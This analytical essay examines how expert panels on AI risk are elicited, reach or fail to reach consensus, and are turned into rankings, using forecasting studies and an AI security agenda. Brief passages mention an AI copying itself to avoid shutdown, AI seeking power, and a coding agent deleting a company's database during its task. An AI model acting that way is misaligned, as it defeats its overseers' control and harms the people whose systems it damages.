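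Civil society members don't automatically provide balance either. Lurie and colleagues found 44 cases in which patient groups disclosed outside funding or similar ties when they spoke at FDA meetings. In 32 of them, the money came from a company the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given such ties less attention than those of its scientific members. On an AI panel, a non-profit might depend on money from the foundation that will use the ranking.

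A reasonable compromise is to let people with a direct financial interest in a project explain how it would work and answer questions, but not rate it. Organisers need stricter rules than members because an organiser's choice of formula affects every project's rank, while an exaggerated rating from one of 14 members affects only one project's average.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Paying members for accuracy gives them a reason to be honest, provided the organiser will eventually learn the answer. The quadratic scoring rule, often called the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the squared difference, and a member believes there is a 30% chance that thieves will steal a leading AI model's weights by the end of 2027. By the member's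 own estimate, the expected payment is $79 for reporting 30%, which is the highest possible, and $75 for reporting 10%.

| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment the member should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |

The honest answer pays best. In general, if a member believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected penalty is:

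p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The member can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only if r equals p. Squaring is essential because, if the organiser subtracted $100 times the plain difference instead, the honest answer of 30% would pay $58 on average, while an answer of 0% would pay $70.

However, the reward does little to counter a large outside interest. In this example, saying 50% instead of 30% costs a member only $4 on average, which won't deter someone who expects a $1 million contract if the forecast is alarming. The reward will do more to discourage carelessness.

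Giving a prize only to the best forecaster can also undo the incentive to report honestly. Suppose 20 members all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening. If they all say so, each has a 5% chance of the prize. If one says 100% instead, that member wins if the event happens, and so has a 60% chance of the prize. The organiser should therefore pay every member according to their own score.

### Rewards when nobody will know the answer

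Most questions about priorities will never have a checkable answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that don't communicate. Each person's payment depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group is careful and honest, a member's best guess at its median is the member's own best estimate of the truth.

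When panel members are rewarded for matching each other's answers, each has a reason to be lazy if the others are. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say 0, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they get a prize whenever their answers match. The researchers argue that one person known to work hard can bring the others to the careful answer, as long as everyone who works hard expects to reach the same number.

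The researchers first tested the idea on questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, measured by a Brier score. Another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. Both groups with incentives made significantly more accurate central estimates than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. When the researchers also scored how well people judged the uncertainty, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly but significantly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters.

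The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that the test wasn't quite reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted an expert panel's answers rather than one another's, so they had good reason to expect those answers to be careful. The test doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary group where members doubt one another's effort.

The second study used two groups of about a dozen forecasters each, all with strong records. In August 2020, they predicted US deaths from COVID-19 that year, with no change in policy and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The groups ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but separate groups can agree and still share a mistake. Their combined median forecast with no change in policy was 280,000 deaths, and the country recorded almost 379,000.

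Reciprocal scoring can reward members for repeating a bias they recognise. If a member believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance but expects the other group to say 20%, the member earns the most by answering close to 20%. After the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%.

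Private knowledge causes a similar and serious problem for a mixed panel. An official who knows about an unreported theft earns more by ignoring it if the other team doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If the other team has 50 people and each has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a 14-person workshop split into two teams of seven, the chance would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. For a classified fact, it could be close to 100%.

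Friends in different groups can also agree on an answer and skip the work. The researchers suggest keeping team membership secret, watching how people reach their forecasts, and comparing each forecast with those of several teams. These precautions are harder to apply in AI security, where many experts already know each other. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless proposes reciprocal scoring for judging long-term risks and how much different measures would reduce them.

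Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, pays people for their own opinions as well as for predicting others'. Each member answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the panel will choose each option. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. The basic formula is:

points for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

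Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is a type of average of members' predictions. Suppose 8 of 20 members say the government should fund AI audits and 12 say it shouldn't, when the predicted shares were 25% for "yes" and 75% for "no". Each member who said "yes" earns ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47 points, and each member who said "no" gets ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22 points. Members earn more points for predicting the shares accurately.

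Members gain by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who favours audits will usually expect more support for them than an opponent does, and will therefore expect the panel as a whole to underestimate that support. The proof requires a large panel whose members start with the same assumptions and don't coordinate.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a charity donation calculated by Prelec's method. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The researchers couldn't check who was telling the truth, but few people would falsely confess to fraud. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the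 method made answers to online surveys more honest.

The method rewards sincere opinions, so it suits value judgements better than reciprocal scoring does. It can't correct an error that members sincerely share, and it is open to collusion. If four of the 12 opponents in the example secretly agree to say "yes" and leave their predictions unchanged, the actual share rises to 60%. Each member who says "yes" then earns ln(0.60 / 0.25), or 0.88 points, and audits appear to have majority support when most members actually oppose them.

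## Feedback, discussion and lasting disagreement

Panel members also change their answers when they have nothing to gain by it. Someone who sees the group's results and moves from 2 to 4 may have read a good argument, realised they had misread the question, or concluded that so many colleagues couldn't all be wrong. The rating is 4 in every case, so an organiser who wants to know whether the panel has learned anything needs to find out why people moved. Months of feedback and discussion about the danger from AI have sometimes changed people's answers very little.

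### Why members change their answers

Some members of the Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues explained in writing why they had changed their ratings. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of AI agents interacting with one another. After reading other members' comments, the expert changed this to "highly vulnerable", because students and teachers now use AI for tutoring, grading and supervising exams, and many schools lack the resources to oversee it. Others kept their ratings. One thought that everyone from AI developers to the public was at least highly vulnerable to false information, and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

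Comments like these can't show how many people followed the majority, because few would admit it. Experiments are more informative. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment Change During Delphi-like Procedures*, compared people who received feedback between rounds with people who just answered again. Forecasts became more accurate when people saw either statistics on the group's answers or its written reasons, but not when they just answered again. However, with either kind of feedback, people in the minority moved towards the majority even when it was wrong.

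Written reasons may be better feedback than statistics. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), people changed their forecasts less after reading reasons than after seeing statistics, but the changes they made after reading reasons were more likely to be improvements.

An organiser could test whether seeing the majority's ratings sways panellists by randomly splitting the panel after the first round. One half would see only the panellists' reasons, while the other would see the same reasons and a chart of the ratings. If ratings converge much more in the second half than in the first, the chart is probably responsible for the difference. Saeri and colleagues showed everyone both, so their study can't separate the effect of the chart from that of the reasons.

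### When convergence improves accuracy

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average, everyone's estimates, or no information about the others' answers. When they saw information about the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not improve significantly. The range of answers also became a worse guide to the truth, which was more often near the edge of the range or outside it.

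In a reply, Farrell (2011) pointed out that the typical individual had become more accurate. This can happen without the group's average improving. If the right answer is 100 and two people who said 80 and 130 both move to 105, each is closer to the truth, but their average was already 105. Such convergence may help panel members, but it does not help a funder who uses only the panel's average.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a group's average answer can improve when people see each other's answers. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 to answer estimation questions. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others, so no one had more influence than anyone else. These groups' averages became more accurate, because people with good first answers tended to revise them less, so the others moved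 towards those answers. In other groups, one central person influenced everybody, and the average improved or got worse depending on that person's estimate.

In an invented example, the true answer is 100 and three people estimate 80, 100 and 180, so their average is 120. Some or all of them then move their estimates halfway to that average.

| Who moves | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
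| All three | 100, 110, 150 | 120 |
| Everyone except the person who said 100 | 100, 100, 150 | 116.7 |
| Everyone except the person who said 180 | 100, 110, 180 | 130 |

When every panel member moves the same fraction of the way toward the group average, the spread of estimates narrows but the average stays the same. The average improves only if the members who keep their original estimates are the ones who know more, and a member who is badly wrong and refuses to move makes it worse.

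On an AI panel, nobody can be sure which kind of person is refusing to change their answer. Confidence is a poor guide, since it was unrelated to how much people changed their answers in the experiment by Rowe and colleagues. A famous researcher may also have the same influence at a workshop as the central person had in Becker and colleagues' groups. Organisers can limit this influence by collecting ratings privately and sharing members' written reasons anonymously, with equal space for each.

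### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most panels give members little time to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022, gave participants four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts in roughly equal numbers, and the organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasons.

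The two groups stayed far apart on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The groups often agreed, however, about what AI would be able to do in the near future.

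*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which says that perfectly rational people must assign identical probabilities if they start with the same beliefs, know one another's probabilities and know that everyone is rational. Real people start with different beliefs, so even intelligent people who know each other's forecasts can go on disagreeing. For example, someone who thinks the world nearly always changes slowly and someone who thinks a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one can draw different conclusions from the same facts.

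Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence for their existing view, and do so more freely when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term. This pattern would also fit a sincere belief that AI will be manageable for some years and then very dangerous.

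The organisers also could not settle the matter by trusting the group with the better record. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Looking for the questions that divide the sides

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two groups had not really understood each other. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 people they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The researchers defined an existential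 catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, usually with a moderator. In these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for questions that might divide them.

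| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
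| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small changes in the first two rows may have had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said that governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. There was no control group that made forecasts over the same weeks without talking, so nobody can say how much the discussion contributed.

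Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. The last two rows suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics also thought AI could well turn out badly, but they expected that to take centuries.

The researchers called a question a "crux" if learning its answer by about 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. A crux can bring two people's views closer even before anyone knows the answer. In an invented example, a worried person and a sceptic consider whether an independent tester will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

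| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tester finds this by 2030 | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as forecast now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if a tester finds it | 24% | 5.5% | 18.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no tester finds it | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap narrows in both cases because the two people expect different results, so whoever is more surprised moves further. If they gave the finding the same probability, and the worried person remained more worried, their expected gap would not change, so the gap could narrow after one result only if it widened after the other. Organisers seeking a crux should therefore look for events that the two sides expect to turn out differently.

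Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. One of the best was much like the example, but it would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The worried participants' best cruxes concerned research on making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics would change their minds more if they saw AI seek power harmfully or help create lethal technologies. The economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were a weak crux.

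This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly. Rosenberg and colleagues found some of the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. A panel with more people in the middle might converge further. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said such a project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

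Large disagreements about probability don't always change the decision. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. A funder who agrees can act without waiting for the two sides to converge. It is worth asking both sides what they would fund first before spending eight weeks discussing their probabilities.

### Disagreements about words, facts and values

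Expert panels on risks other than AI can also end in disagreement. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) describes a Delphi study of about 60 experts from fields such as biology, medicine, public health and national security. Even at the end, their estimates of the chance of a large biological attack within ten years ranged from almost none to near certainty. An official who consulted only two or three of them could have formed almost any view of the threat. Few attacks have ever happened and anyone planning one keeps it secret, so the experts had little evidence that could have resolved their disagreement.

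That disagreement was largely factual, since more evidence about attackers could in principle reduce it. Other disagreements are definitional, meaning that people use the same word for different things, and the organiser may be able to resolve them by rewriting the question. Normative disagreements concern what matters or what people ought to do, and can remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. One way to tell these types apart is to ask members what would change their answer. If they mention a measurement, the disagreement is at least partly factual. If they say "it depends what you mean", the question needs rewording.

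Saeri and colleagues sort their panel's disagreements similarly. They describe disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed. They call disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by interacting AI agents depends partly on how much blame a distant contributor should bear. On severity, experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes are, and they disagreed more about risks with few precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

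The panel's comments don't fit this account neatly. On vulnerability, one expert wrote that governments can't be vulnerable to a failure of governance because they are the ones who fail, which is a point about the meaning of "vulnerable". On responsibility, one expert made a purely normative argument, comparing chatbot makers to makers of solar cells, who shouldn't have to look after unemployed coal miners. Another thought the majority misunderstood what developers of general-purpose AI can technically do to stop their systems polluting the information people rely on, which is a factual claim that engineers could help to settle.

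Disagreement over definitions also made it harder for experts to rate the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Some objected that AI has no real goals. Another replied that a coding agent is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters if it deletes a company's database while working through a task list it wrote itself. The two sides may have expected the same accidents and disagreed only about how to classify them. An organiser could avoid the argument by describing the behaviour without the word "goal".

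Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. Rosenberg and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial collaboration is better at identifying what a disagreement is about than at resolving it. That is still useful, because a funder who knows which test would change people's minds can pay for it.

### What counts as consensus

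Organisers need a rule for deciding when a panel agrees, and should set it before they see the ratings. Diamond and colleagues (2014), who reviewed 100 Delphi studies, found that the most common kind of rule required a minimum percentage of members to agree, with a median threshold of 75%.

For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues set two conditions. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Two sets of 20 ratings show how the rule works:

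| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | thirteen 4s, five 5s, two 2s | eleven 4s, seven 5s, two 2s |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Within one point of the median | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Exactly on the median | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Consensus | Yes | No |

The sets differ only in that two people in the second chose 5 instead of 4. The second set has the higher average, 4.15 compared with 4.05, but is classed as "no consensus". A reader who sees that label might think the second panel was badly divided, even though 18 of its 20 members gave high ratings.

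The supplement to the Delphi study gives a different version of the rule, which requires more than 50% on the median, and the second set would meet it. Some chart captions mention only the 90% condition. These differences can change which results count as agreed, so a study should state one rule and use it throughout.

The rule also affects where consensus appears. On vulnerability, 81% of the results with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But 5 is the top of the scale, so a median of 5 requires more than half the ratings to be 5s. Those results automatically meet the 50% condition and start close to the 60% one, whereas a median of 3 can occur with far fewer than half the ratings at 3. The rule also has an opposite effect, because ratings within one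 point of 5 can only be 4 or 5, while those within one point of 3 can be 2, 3 or 4. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the experts and how much from the rule.

A consensus rule based on 90% of a panel can also be met when a whole sector disagrees. In both sets of ratings in the table, the two people who answered 2 could be the only government members. Officials made up about 5% of the Delphi study's members with a known employer. If they made up the same share of the people rating an item, all of them could have rejected the majority view without preventing consensus.

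### Splits that an average hides

Suppose ten people from industry and ten from academia rate three proposals. For shared incident reports, half of each group gives a 3 and half gives a 4. For outside testing before release, the industry members give two 1s, six 2s and two 4s, while the academics give two 4s and eight 5s. For a temporary halt to training, half of each group gives a 2 and half gives a 5.

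| Proposal | Panel average | Standard deviation | Industry average | Academic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Outside testing before release | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Temporary halt to training | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three proposals have the same average, but the panel is close to agreement only on the first. The standard deviation shows that people are divided over the other two, but not that the two sectors disagree with each other on one and are each split internally on the other. Companies might resist outside testing as a group, but they would probably disagree among themselves about a halt.

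The organiser can measure how much of a split lies between the sectors. For outside testing, each sector's average is 1.3 away from the panel's average. With groups of equal size, square that distance and divide it by the square of the standard deviation:

1.3² / 1.5² = 1.69 / 2.25 ≈ 75%

About three-quarters of the variation in ratings is therefore between the sectors. For the temporary halt, the same calculation gives zero.

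The average probabilities of catastrophe that lead MIT FutureTech's public summary of the Delphi study hide large differences too. For dangerous capabilities, the average of 21.5% had a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, which gives a rough standard deviation for the 120 or so individual answers:

(26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

(A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide.) The standard deviation can exceed the average here only if the answers are very lopsided, because no one can give a probability below zero. Many experts must have given figures well under 21.5%, and a smaller number far higher ones.

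### What to publish

Besides averages for any group large enough to protect its members, readers need to know how many people chose each rating and the main reasons on each side. An entry for the outside-testing proposal might read:

> Outside testing before release received an average rating of 3.5 from 20 members. Two members answered 1, six answered 2, none answered 3, four answered 4 and eight answered 5. The ten industry members gave it an average of 2.2, and the ten academics gave it 4.8. Supporters think companies overlook flaws in their own systems. Opponents think no outside group can run these tests well enough yet. Most people on both sides said they would reconsider after a trial in which outsiders tested ten models and companies reported which flaws they had already known about.

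A minister could learn from this entry that the dispute is mostly factual and that a trial might reduce it, whereas an average of 3.5 would only have made the proposal look mediocre.

First-round ratings are worth publishing beside the final ones for members who answered both rounds. If the spread halves but the average barely moves and few members explain their changes, readers should be wary of treating the new agreement as stronger evidence. The organiser can ask anyone who changes an answer by two or more points to explain why in a sentence.

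People who hold a minority view should be able to describe it themselves, because a summary by someone who disagrees may leave out their best argument. In the language model's summary of the Delphi panel's comments, the objection that AI has no real goals took up part of a sentence, and the expert who argued against it was responding to the summary. Saeri and colleagues also showed members the original comments, so a careful reader could check the summary against them.

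## Turning ratings into a ranking

A funder with 68 proposals needs them ranked, whereas a minister weighing one proposal can read every rating and the reasons behind it. The rule that turns ratings into a ranking can matter as much as the ratings. In the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, a national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, but it would have tied for seventh at best if the researchers had simply averaged the ratings.

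### How the agenda produced two lists

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 senior experts to opening interviews, and five took part. The interviews led to a list of about 60 projects, which grew to 68 at a workshop with 14 members. Members rated each project's importance from 1 to 5 and could leave some ratings blank. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, then each spent an hour scoring how much work every project would take. Finally, two researchers counted existing efforts from roughly the past five years, leaving out student projects, hackathon demonstrations and ideas nobody had put into practice.

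Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers replaced them with new numbers:

| Member's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number used in the average | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

They say this remapping reflects the wording of the guide members used when rating. They then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its average importance by its average effort × (existing efforts + 1).

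The ten projects that scored highest for importance were mostly large undertakings for governments or hard engineering problems. The ten most cost-effective were mostly shared tools, such as a hub of security guides, specifications for red-teaming and advice on responding to incidents. Gekker and colleagues explain that the field lacks such tools, so a modest investment could bring large returns. Irregular adds that many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out, and that no single organisation could do them all.

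The lists in the agenda's summary differ slightly from the scores. The summary combines two projects on sharing information, ranked second and seventh for importance, into one entry, which makes room for the 11th-place project, a risk-management framework for AI agents. Its cost-effectiveness list omits auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score (1.74), so a funder who read only that list would miss one of the strongest candidates. The protocols were apparently left out because they were already on the importance list, but the risk-management framework appears on both.

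### Working backwards to the votes

Gekker and colleagues don't publish individual ratings, but they give each project's average and standard deviation to two decimal places. That is enough to work out how many members chose each rating. For the deterrence strategy, the figures fit nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2.

(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 9 = 46.89

The importance scores in the table come from the agenda. The vote counts and the averages on the original scale were reconstructed with the same arithmetic.

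| Rank | Project | Number of 5s, 4s, 3s and 2s | Importance score | Average on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter attacks on AI systems | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 5, 6, 1, 0 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects data and model weights while in use | 4, 7, 0, 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |
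| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 4, 5, 1, 1 | 41.00 | 4.09 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships to invest in security | 4, 6, 2, 0 | 38.50 | 4.17 |
| 7 | Better channels for sharing information and incidents | 3, 4, 1, 1 | 37.89 | 4.00 |
| 8 | Auditing protocols | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 36.83 | 3.83 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 4, 6, 2, 1 | 35.54 | 4.00 |
| 10 | Provable limits on what AI can do | 3, 5, 2, 0 | 35.20 | 4.10 |

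These counts reproduce the published average and the standard deviation on the remapped scale for all ten projects. The agenda also gives standard deviations on the original scale, but seven of those match the counts only if one rating is left out (for confidential computing, one of the 4s). A spreadsheet formula that skipped one member would explain the mismatch.

Nobody rated confidential computing below 4, while three of the nine people who rated the deterrence strategy gave it less than 4. On the original scale, confidential computing has the highest average of the ten projects and the deterrence strategy ties for seventh. The remapping puts the deterrence strategy ahead because its four 5s contribute 400 of its 422 points. Ranking all ten projects by the share of members who gave a 5, and breaking ties by the share of 4s, produces the same order as the remapping.

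### Is a 5 worth ten 4s?

A plain average also relies on an assumption, that all the steps between levels are equal. If the guide led members to see each level as about ten times as important as the one below, the remapping is closer to what they meant. But the guide described the levels in words, so the researchers had to translate them into numbers.

Which option ranks first depends on how the ratings are converted into numbers. If each step up from 3 multiplied importance by nine instead of ten, a 4 would count as 9 and a 5 as 81. Intelligence sharing would then rank first with 38.33, ahead of the deterrence strategy with 38.22. Any wording of the scale seems unlikely to make clear to panel members whether a step means nine times or ten times.

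Economists have studied the same problem in surveys of happiness. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) proposes a measure of how far a set of numbers departs from equal steps. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring levels, divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale. The agenda's remapping scores about 0.76 because the step from 4 to 5 covers 90 of its 110 points. In their experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people departed only mildly from equal steps and that extreme departures were rare.

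Workshop members may have behaved differently because they had a guide that described each level. An organiser who wants a 5 to count as ten 4s should print the numbers beside the answers so members know what they are choosing.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates based on rating scales. Changing the scale usually didn't change the direction of an effect, but it often changed the relative size of two effects. Similar caution applies to the agenda's scores. The deterrence strategy's importance score is more than five times the security hub's 8.75, but their averages on the original scale are 4.00 and 2.75.

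Some comparisons hold under any remapping that keeps the levels in order. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, explain the condition, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. One project dominates another if, at every level of the scale, at least as large a share of its ratings reach that level, and at one or more levels a larger share do. Here are three of the projects:

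| Project | Rated 5 | Rated 4 or more | Rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Intelligence sharing | 42% | 92% | 100% |
| Public-private partnerships | 33% | 83% | 100% |

Intelligence sharing dominates the partnerships, so its average will be higher whatever numbers the researchers assign to the ratings. Neither intelligence sharing nor the deterrence strategy dominates the other, so their order depends on those numbers. In the top ten, intelligence sharing dominates seven of the other nine projects, while the deterrence strategy dominates only auditing protocols. Researchers can run this check in a few minutes to separate disputes about the scale from differences in what members thought.

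### What one member can change

Because a 5 is worth 90 points more than a 4, one member's choice between the two can move a project several places. If one of the ten people who rated provable limits had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its score would have risen from 35.20 to 44.20 and its rank from tenth to fourth. If one of the deterrence strategy's 5s had been a 4, its score would have fallen to 36.89 and its rank to seventh.

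Missing ratings can also change the ranking. Only nine of the 14 members rated the deterrence strategy. If a tenth member had given it a 4, which is hardly a criticism, its score would have dropped to 43.20, putting it in third place.

The score's standard error is large too. The nine ratings have a standard deviation of about 50.5 on the remapped scale (47.6 in the agenda, which divides by nine instead of eight):

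50.5 / √9 ≈ 17

The first and tenth projects are 11.7 points apart. If their ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 points, so the panel's ratings can't show which of the two is more important. The actual standard error may be smaller because many of the same people rated both projects, and a member who rates everything highly raises both scores.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements, and that the remapping may amplify extreme ratings. The remapping also produces very large standard deviations. In their example, seven 4s and three 5s have a standard deviation of 0.48 on the original scale but 43.5 after remapping. They considered the larger figure a misleading measure of disagreement, so their ranking tables show disagreement on the original scale, in shades from white to red.

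That is a fair way to show whether members agreed, but it doesn't help a reader judge the ranking. Confidential computing has one of the palest shades because everyone gave it a 4 or a 5, but its rank depends almost entirely on how many members chose each. Since the researchers ranked the projects by remapped scores, a reader needs the standard deviation of those scores, which is in an appendix, to see how firm the ranks are.

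### Cost-effectiveness follows its denominator

Dividing a project's importance score by its cost-effectiveness score gives the formula's denominator, effort × (existing efforts + 1). The last column of this table shows this value, calculated from the agenda's rounded figures.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of security guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
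| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Advice on responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Risk-management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems | 29.13 | 0.65 | 45 |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 | 55 |
| Security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 60 |
| Analysis of how AI hacking could affect society | 13.18 | 0.53 | 25 |
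| Shared terminology | 15.20 | 0.51 | 30 |
| Confidential computing, for comparison | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,000 |

Confidential computing is about five times as important as the hub by these scores, but its denominator is roughly 500 times as large. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the 11 most cost-effective have denominators between about 4 and 60, and the other nine start at around 230. So the finding that cheap, shared tools come first is partly built into the formula. If a list contains a few easy projects that hardly anyone has started, the formula will rank them near the top unless members think they are nearly worthless.

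This makes the effort scale very important, but the agenda doesn't print it. It mentions a rubric but omits the levels, the effort scores and the counts of existing efforts. If effort ran from 1 to 5, confidential computing's denominator would require more than 300 existing efforts, each large enough to make substantial progress, which seems unlikely. If the researchers stretched the effort scale as they stretched the importance scale, and confidential computing scored around 100, about 20 existing efforts would be enough. This guess would also fit their statement that the counts had less influence than importance or effort. But readers can't confirm it, or tell whether a project ranked low because it is hard or because many groups are already working on it.

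Importance still affects the ranking when a single 5 supplies most of a project's score. The hub's figures fit 12 ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The 5 contributes 100 of the hub's 105 points. If that member had chosen 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33. The hub would then have dropped from first place in cost-effectiveness to 11th or lower. Advice on responding to incidents also has only one 5, and without it, its cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.35.

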